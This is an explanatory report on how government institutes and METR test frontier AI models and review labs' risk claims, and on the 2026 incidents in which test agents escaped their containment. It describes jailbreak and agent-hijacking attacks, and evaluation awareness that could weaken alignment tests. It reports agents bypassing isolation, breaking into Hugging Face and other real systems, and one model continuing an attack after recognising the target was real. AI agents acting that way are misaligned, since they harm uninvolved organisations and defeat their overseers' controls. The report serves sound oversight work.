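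eWeek calls this a 30-day pause, but the order does not make anyone wait. It expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form while building "significant institutional architecture". That seems right, because a later president or Congress could make the review compulsory without having to invent the tests or decide which agency runs them.

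CAISI has a small part in this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) suggests the new assessments may build on CAISI's existing ones. But the order does not list NIST among the bodies the NSA director should consult when designating a model.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the government finished the detailed framework by its deadline at the start of August, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Officials went through it with companies on 4 August and had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Only participating companies would see the details, so other companies, researchers and US allies had to guess at them, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under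 wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

People briefed on the framework told Axios in August that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" (*Scoop*, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reported that its sources still did not know who would have access to the models or review them.

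The government has good reason to classify the benchmarks and thresholds, since an attacker could learn from them which abilities worry it most. But the framework itself is not classified, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Publishing who reviews a model, what the lab must supply and how it can dispute a finding would not reveal any test questions.

### How the two institutes tested OpenAI's safeguards

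OpenAI has described in unusual detail how each institute tested its systems in 2025. UK AISI began in May and continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user, and the August release of GPT-5. It tested whether someone could get past both systems' safeguards against biological misuse.

For this testing, OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and "helpful-only" models with certain guardrails removed. It also let the testers read the written reasoning of the separate AI models it uses to monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI switched off selected protections so that UK AISI could attack one layer at a time, and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

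The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across a range of forbidden requests. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built custom versions to follow up on particular findings.

UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of the flaws had let malicious inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation. In response to the reports, OpenAI changed parts of the product, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of the classifiers that detect dangerous content.

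According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many alerts, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded. This wording suggests that UK AISI could still find such attacks. OpenAI does not say how many it found, how many attacks the testers tried, or whether any reported flaw remained when GPT-5 was released, so outsiders can see that OpenAI fixed things but cannot measure the improvement.

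UK AISI had advantages that a real attacker would lack, so a dozen reports do not mean there were a dozen easy ways in. Giving the testers those advantages was still sensible, because a determined group could spend years on the problem and UK AISI had a few months.

CAISI instead tested whether an attacker could take over ChatGPT Agent. It used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released product. It found two new vulnerabilities that, in some circumstances, could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

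CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find these flaws. The team at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless, but then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, in which malicious instructions in the material an agent reads redirect what it does. The complete attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. Since CAISI had attacked the released version, ordinary users were probably exposed until the fix.

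"About half" could mean 10 successes in 20 attempts, with a 95% interval of 30–70%, or 100 in 200, with an interval of 43–57%. The difference hardly matters for a security flaw, because an attack that works 30% of the time also needs fixing, but it would matter a lot if a release decision depended on whether the rate was above 40%.

OpenAI does not report that either institute judged whether it should release the products. The work was more like a security test that a company commissions than an inspection. That probably helped it go quickly, since OpenAI had little to fear from showing the testers a weakness.

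### China's registration and question banks

China regulates generative AI services mainly through its 2023 Interim Measures, and technical standards supply the details, as Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains. Providers must register and submit an assessment if their service is open to the public and could shape opinion or mobilise people.

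The current standard for these assessments is GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, but one of its purposes is to support registration, so ignoring it would be risky for a provider. It is based on a 2024 technical document, which AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* reproduces in English.

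The standard requires at least 90% of a model's sampled output to be free of 31 listed risks. An appendix gives reference methods for measuring this, along with two tests of when the model refuses to answer:

| Questions | Minimum number in the bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for unsafe content | 2,000 | 1,000 for human checking and 1,000 for automated checking | At least 90% of output safe |
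| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

Providers should update all three banks at least once a month. The questions a model should answer cover topics such as China's political system, history and culture, so a provider cannot pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive. The 90% requirement applies to the model's output before any further processing, so a filter added afterwards does not count towards it.

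A sample of 1,000 questions gives a far more precise score than 40 hacking tasks. At a score of 90%, the 95% interval is about two percentage points either way. But the pass mark applies to all 31 risks combined. If the bank has 2,000 questions, including 50 on the promotion of terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of those 50. A model that answered only those 25 unsafely would score about 97.5%. It could fail every question on three risks of this size and still pass with about 92.5%.

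The provider also has a lot of freedom in choosing the questions. The appendix calls for at least 50 on each of 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 on each of the other 14, which comes to 1,130. The provider decides what the remaining 870 cover and could choose subjects its model handles well.

Providers can carry out the assessment themselves and must be ready to repeat it in-house after important updates. The standard is also meant as a reference for regulators and third-party evaluators, but it neither requires providers to hire an evaluator nor sets independence criteria for one. It requires different people to label training data and review the labels, but apparently allows the same employee to write the safety test's questions and grade the answers. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, alongside government bodies including a research institute of the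 Ministry of Public Security.

The standard calls for more record-keeping than California's SB 53 does. An assessor should find test results in a service's training records and a new assessment on file after every important update. But its method for testing a model's output does not mention recording model settings, repeating attempts or keeping the answers. A later reviewer might have the score and the question bank but be unable to check how the provider graded each answer.

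The standard mostly concerns content. The 31 risks it covers include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, nine kinds of discrimination, unfair competition and breaches of privacy. A few, such as endangering national security, could overlap with the dangers CAISI studies. However, none of the tests measures whether a model has the skill to help build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, so the lab in the invented example could pass without mentioning its hacking results.

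Registration should still give Chinese officials more power over a launch than CAISI or UK AISI has. It is less clear how strictly Chinese officials will apply the standard. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown University group that published the English translation, doubts that the more demanding measures can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

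### Authority, staff and politics

Government testers don't depend on the lab for contracts, and they can draw on classified expertise. Testers can't judge whether a score of 30% on a hacking test is dangerous unless they know what attackers can already do and which systems they are trying to enter. Intelligence agencies know more about this than any lab or nonprofit, and CAISI can use their knowledge without showing it to the company.

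CAISI could still lose access to a lab's models. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that CAISI is not independent of industry influence because it relies on voluntary agreements and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. That role does not prove that CAISI is lenient, and the attack on ChatGPT Agent was a tough test. But if CAISI harshly criticised a lab in public, the lab might provide its next model late or with its safeguards on, and outsiders would not know the reason.

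Hatheway would prefer a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with stable funding and their own computing power. The institutes would publish their results and also study matters such as privacy, which she thinks a review focused on national security neglects. Her main example of good independent work is the nonprofit evaluator METR, which gets early access and computing credits from the labs it tests. So unless a law guaranteed access, her network would depend on the labs' goodwill, much as CAISI does.

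It would also compete with CAISI for the same few people. According to Hatheway, nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry because universities cannot match the pay, and neither can governments. CAISI completed its first 40 evaluations between August 2024 and May 2026, an average of about two a month, while also writing guidance and standards.

The institute's political problems are harder to fix than its pay. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, became CAISI's director in 2026, and the administration pushed him out after four days. Tom's Hardware reports that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up equity in the company to take the job. Someone who has just left a lab arguably shouldn't oversee tests of its models. But the administration was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to loosen its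 limits on autonomous weapons, so it is hard to tell whether officials removed him over a conflict of interest or out of hostility to the company. Written criteria that applied to former employees of every lab would have made the reason clear.

The administration has since renamed the institute, now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, in line with Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". In October 2026 he created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies. It reports directly to him and his chief of staff, and its task is to keep America in the lead, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Given that goal, an official's discovery of a serious fault in an American model shortly before its launch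 would be unwelcome.

CAISI had no permanent basis in law as of May 2026. Some lawmakers had introduced bills to give it one, but none had passed, according to Tom's Hardware. A president could therefore change its work considerably without asking Congress.

Most of CAISI's 40 or more evaluations have no public report, though NIST lists a joint test with the British institute before a model's release and an evaluation of several models from DeepSeek, the Chinese company. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI did not need the company's cooperation and had no access to lose by criticising it. American labs that keep their models closed have much more power to negotiate over what CAISI publishes.

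*White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing evaluation reports and to send the results through internal government channels. The claim comes from a minor outlet and is unconfirmed. If it is true, readers will have to rely on the labs' accounts of government tests, and a lab can describe the flaws it fixed and leave out the others.

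### Who checks the institutes' own methods

Like its testers, most of the people who review CAISI's work are government employees. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies who regularly give feedback on its evaluations. They can point out an unrealistic hacking task or a missing threat, but they do not publish their comments.

Joint testing adds a team that answers to a different government. When the American and British institutes test the same model, each can check whether the other gets a similar result. This works best if they use different tasks and tools. If both use the same 40 tasks, for example, and ten of those cannot be solved, both will understate the model's ability and their matching results will falsely reassure them. The international network of government institutes also publishes guidance on testing, but its members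 are setting standards for their own work.

NIST invites public comment on some draft guidance, so outside researchers can criticise a method before the institute adopts it. In July 2026 it also launched a programme that tests models on sequestered data, meaning questions kept from developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Secrecy makes it harder for a lab to train its model on the answers, but it prevents outsiders from spotting bad questions. This problem is most severe for the NSA's classified benchmarks, which only people with security clearance can examine.

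In October, CAISI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent escapes its operator's controls during training or evaluation. They include watching for unexpected activity, stopping unwanted behaviour and confirming containment before agents resume work. The guidance is for frontier developers, but government testers need it too, since a UK AISI test reached live systems in July 2026.

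A lab that thinks an institute has made a mistake can raise it privately and can publish its own account, as OpenAI did. Independent researchers usually have neither the result nor the record behind it. The institutes could partly address this by exchanging random samples of their transcripts, including discarded runs, and publishing each other's opinions of the work. They could do this without revealing the tasks or any weakness that a lab had yet to fix.

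## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has reviewed the written arguments that Anthropic makes about the risk from its Claude models, whereas government testers mostly run their own tests on a model. It published five reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, along with a longer assessment of how fast Anthropic's development is accelerating. METR agreed with Anthropic in every review that the risk was low, but in May 2026 it found that the company's evidence did not support that conclusion. In November, Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version of the longer assessment.

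### METR and Anthropic's policy on outside review

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as ARC Evals, part of the Alignment Research Center, and took its present name in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though labs give it access to models and free tokens, the units they use to measure model usage.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing severe risks, covers its risk reports. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the first one, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations that the policy might later impose. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists changes to the policy's rules on redaction and on how the company governs and reviews the reports. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with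 a role in Anthropic's governance, can request an outside review of the August report but had not done so. METR reviewed two sections anyway, so METR's reviews seem to have depended mostly on Anthropic's willingness to take part.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company uses outside reviewers. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Outside reviewers therefore see the evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

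### How METR checks a written argument

In a risk report, Anthropic breaks its main conclusion into smaller claims and supports each with tests, surveys or past experience. The August report's section on misalignment, which means a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, has eight main claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that Anthropic has missed. Anthropic gives four arguments for this claim. It concludes from its experience with earlier models that such misalignment is "unlikely", and concludes the same from its alignment tests. The other two arguments concern how Anthropic trains its models, and from these it concludes only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

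A reviewer has to ask whether these arguments are independent. Suppose each one alone would divide the odds of hidden misalignment by 3. Four independent arguments would divide the odds by 81, but four that relied on the same evidence would divide them by only about 3. A model could pass the alignment tests by recognising that it is being tested and behaving well in response. If Anthropic used similar tests on its earlier models, the same flaw would also weaken the argument from experience.

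For the first review, METR read redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report, then asked for more evidence, which it received in writing and in conversation. It judged the "adequacy of information", including whether Anthropic presented its evidence clearly and whether a little more evidence could have significantly changed METR's opinion. It also judged "analytical rigor", or how well the reasoning supported the conclusions. It then listed its disagreements and recommended ways to reduce the risk.

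METR also looked at whether Anthropic's stated reasons justified the redactions and whether the public version accurately showed where they were. The STREAM proposal assigns a similar job to an independent party.

Anthropic sometimes revises a report during the review. When it did so in March and May 2026, METR published separate reviews of the original and revised versions and recommended that readers use the review of the original. Publishing both keeps a public record of faults that Anthropic later corrected.

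| Review published | Anthropic's document | What METR saw | METR's verdict on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Pilot sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, and further non-public evidence | Low |
| 12 March 2026 | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | An unredacted version and other materials | Very low but not negligible |
| 8 May 2026 | Section on automated research in the February 2026 report | The section and additional non-public materials | Very low, but Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show it |
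| 20 October 2026 | Section on misalignment in the August 2026 report | The internal version of the report only | Low |
| 5 November 2026 | Section on automated research in the August 2026 report | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Low, but the models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

### The two sabotage reports

In the pilot report, Anthropic considered whether Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the evidence generally clear and reasonably complete, and the redactions justified on balance.

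METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. The model can write out its reasoning before it answers, which lets people check it for signs of bad intentions. METR replied that Anthropic had not said precisely which tasks it meant, and that the claim did not cover simple thoughts, such as noticing a test. In theory, the model could do a lot of what METR called "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without this being obvious from Anthropic's evaluations. METR thought this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, so the objection only slightly reduced its confidence in the conclusion.

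By the Opus 4.6 report, METR was more worried about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. METR thought this might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment tests. The tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew of, which suggested that they might have missed other behaviour of the same kind. METR still agreed with the report's overall conclusion, but said that several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments.

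The public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and METR said it would have been less confident without that experience. Anthropic did not have this evidence when it released the model, so a reviewer with the same report and access before the release would have had weaker grounds for agreeing with the company.

Two weeks after that review, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. The sabotage report describes safeguards of this general kind. Someone who only reads such a report can ask whether its argument allows for imperfect monitoring, but is unlikely to find vulnerabilities like these.

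### The staff survey in the February 2026 report

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Such automation might rapidly produce dangerous technology or more powerful AI. Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of AI research skill, monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a survey of how staff used the model.

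METR concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR objected to how Anthropic had framed the survey. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one.

An invented survey shows how much a small sample and one missing answer can matter. Suppose a lab asks 20 researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague. Nineteen say no and one leaves the question blank. If a proportion *p* of all the lab's researchers would say yes, the chance that *n* randomly chosen people all say no is

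(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. The treatment of the blank answer changes the limit:

| Treatment of the blank answer | "Yes" answers | 95% upper limit on the share who would say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0 of 19 | 14.6% |
| Counted as "no" | 0 of 20 | 13.9% |
| Counted as "yes" | 1 of 20 | 21.6% |

The last row also has to allow for the chance of exactly one "yes". Counting the blank as a "no" barely changes the limit, but it hides the possibility that the missing researcher, who might be the one who uses the model most, disagreed with everyone else. Even if the count is accurate, about one researcher in seven might still think the model could do the job.

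These limits account only for sampling error. If the wording of a question leads people towards "no", asking 200 of them will narrow the limits but won't remove the bias. The researchers may also share a mistaken view of the model, because they work in the same place and hear the same things about it.

Another problem is that a researcher who can only answer "yes" or "no" would give the same answer about a model that does a tenth of a junior colleague's work and one that does nine-tenths. METR similarly objected that Anthropic's whole argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR's later assessment supports this objection. In October 2026, people still directed Anthropic's research, but METR thought the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, largely with the help of AI.

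METR recommended a bigger sample, different framing and finer answer options. It also wanted Anthropic to report other evidence that could give earlier signs of AI progress.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of what it had learned since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated research and development in any of them. The lack of public reports is weaker evidence, because a company that had automated its research might not disclose it. But many people had access to Opus 4.6, and it would have been hard for all of them to keep a dramatic result secret.

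Anthropic responded by preparing changes to the section, and METR assessed them in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR expected the public report to match those changes in content, if not in exact wording, and promised another review if further changes materially affected its opinion. The process led Anthropic to revise its argument, but only about three months after the report's date.

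Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions this time, and METR did not review whether the company was right to keep its non-public evidence out of the report. A lab can publish a report with no redactions and still withhold much of the evidence by leaving it out of the draft, which a reviewer who checks only redactions would miss.

### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

METR's October review, the most limited of the five, covered the misalignment section. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

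Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they made only minor changes after the company's feedback and did not alter any conclusions. Still, if a company can block a critical review, readers can't know whether the published ones are typical. METR said it expected different terms in future, because it had agreed to this review before Anthropic announced its new arrangements for evaluators who work inside the company.

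For its November review of the section on automated research, METR saw both the private and the public versions of Anthropic's report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares their wording. Anthropic said in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

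The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader might have imagined a factor of 1.3. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that METR concluded the public report understated the acceleration overall. Only someone able to read both versions could have found this kind of problem.

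METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, went further, saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its scaling policy (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

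This review came out nearly four months after 15 July. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had finished training two more models in that time, which METR calls Model 3 and Model 4. A careful review of a written report will usually lag behind a lab that trains models this quickly. METR's longer assessment, published the same day, partly made up for the delay by covering the company's progress up to October.

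### Measuring the acceleration at Anthropic

For this assessment, METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held around 15 interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

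METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports some disagreement within the team.

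The main statistic comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first explanation would mean that part of the apparent acceleration was not real. For example, if Anthropic's scores now rise by 19 points a year and appeared to rise by 10 a year before, the ratio is 1.9. If the earlier rate was really 13.6 points a year, the ratio is only 1.4, even though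 the current rate is the same.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. If the overall rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one.

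Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. The figures come from interviews and informal Slack polls, so METR's objections to the February survey apply to them too. If staff are 12 times as productive while model progress has only doubled, much of that progress must depend on things other than their time. They may also be overestimating their gains.

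METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck in data, computing power or algorithmic progress that would take effect within the next 12 months. But it warned that its view had changed during the assessment, so it might have missed something. Whether there is a bottleneck matters a lot for the risk, because one could stop the acceleration from reinforcing itself. The public can't check METR's analysis of the bottlenecks because, as thezvi notes, Anthropic redacted it.

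### The redactions and the reasons for them

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under the terms described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the public version. METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk, but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them.

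METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It had trouble describing some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. METR complained that the public "must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal".

The problem was worse because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. A summary from an honest reviewer might have been enough if the evidence had been clear, but another qualified team might have reached a different estimate from the same data.

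Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, gave a fuller explanation on X, which ETV Bharat reproduced. He accepted that the company had redacted a lot and made it harder for others to check METR's work. But he said the exact causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give rivals a road map for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

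The safety argument is reasonable for details of a training method that another lab could copy. The commercial argument is harder for outsiders to assess, particularly since Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. Evidence of rapid progress might help competitors but also attract investors, so Anthropic had financial reasons both to withhold it and to publish it. The company alone decided which details were too dangerous or valuable to publish.

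The redacted public version of the assessment is still useful because it includes the benchmark estimate, its range and the conflicting result for all developers, which critics can use to question METR's main statistic. METR also found that the August report understated the acceleration, an unwelcome criticism that suggests Anthropic did not control what METR concluded. McCandlish said METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions, and that many of them matched his.

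Anthropic could address most of METR's complaint, without helping its rivals, if it showed the 100-page report to a second reviewer in confidence. That reviewer could publish its own estimate and say whether each redaction was necessary. McCandlish instead promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood against its scaling policy. That analysis may reveal more evidence, but it will not give the public a second independent assessment of the material that remains secret.

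### The terms of the four-company pilot

METR agreed different terms with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a pilot exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It wrote a private report for each company and one public report. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public report. They therefore lacked the veto that Anthropic later had over the October review, though a company could still withhold the evidence behind a criticism from the public.

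METR said that none of the four companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where the public report noted otherwise. This was much more reassuring than what METR could say about Anthropic in November. Because the statement covered all four, readers did not have to wonder whether one had hidden more than the others.

METR needs the companies' cooperation to repeat the exercise. So the "soft pressure" that its employee Rif Saurous described in California could influence a close judgement, even when the company has no right to edit the report.

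## The testing incidents of 2026 and the inquiries that followed

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI models taking hacking tests broke into, or tried to use, the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. Labs, a private contractor and UK AISI made some of the mistakes that allowed this. The organisation responsible for a test usually wrote the main account of what had gone wrong. In the most serious case, an attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let outsiders investigate its agents' behaviour.

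### Who ran the tests and who noticed

The attack on Hugging Face resulted from OpenAI's testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company was running agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. The agents got around both restrictions, and from 11 July they took over some of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and some private data. An unreleased research model did most of this.

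OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over OpenAI's restructuring. The agents then caused an outage on 4 July. The managers who handled it did not know about the message board or understand its significance, so they fixed the security faults they had found and let the tests resume. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after an alert on 19 July.

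OpenAI already had monitors for its models' written reasoning but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations. The tests used an environment from Irregular, a security company that works for several labs. The models were told in their prompt that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left them connected. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

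The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's transcripts for about three months. Occasional spot checks would probably have missed it. A reviewer choosing transcripts at random would have had to read about 55,000 of them, or 39% of the total, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the six runs.

On 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI that its models had also reached the internet during Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one model had broken into a real website that happened to share the fictional target's name. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that misconfigurations at Irregular also led to an incident at Meta.

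UK AISI's incident was different because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, to match the conditions a real attacker would have. It ran 122 attempts at two hacking challenges from 25 to 28 July, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026). Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. One agent tried to get a real software maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

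| Incident | Who ran the test | Who noticed | Public disclosure | Who investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models attack Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI on 19 July | By Hugging Face on 16 July; by OpenAI on 21 July, two days after its alert | OpenAI, with outside advisers; METR and Redwood Research on the agents' behaviour |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems, from April | Anthropic, using Irregular's environment | Anthropic, in its search of old transcripts on 23–24 July | 30 July, about three months after the earliest incident | Anthropic and Irregular; Anthropic was also discussing a review with METR |
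| OpenAI model breaks into a website | Irregular | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August | Irregular |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol act outside the test range, 25–28 July | UK AISI | UK AISI's security monitoring, on 28 July | By 4 August, a week after detection | UK AISI |

UK AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it but did not tell OpenAI for another six days. A lab needs to hear sooner because it may be running the same model in similar tests elsewhere.

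The organisations did publish some unflattering facts about themselves. Anthropic reported that its Opus 4.7 model recognised it was attacking a real company and carried on. UK AISI said that its "evaluation design choices and specific configurations" had partly enabled the behaviour of the agents it was testing, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Out-Law reported that UK AISI's 35-page report listed five possible contributing factors, one of which was that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet.

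Self-reporting depends on the organisation noticing an incident and deciding that it matters. In September, a group led by the Nightingale Collective revealed that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a little-used German wiki for software developers. OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outsiders could reconstruct this case because the wiki's edit history is public, but they would not have access to such records if an incident took place on a private company's server.

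Evaluators also have to protect the access that labs give them. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and had later probed its systems. METR believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information.

### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated the Hugging Face attack with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work. OpenAI invited them for two days, then let them return twice, for a total of six days on site between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, but the team used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

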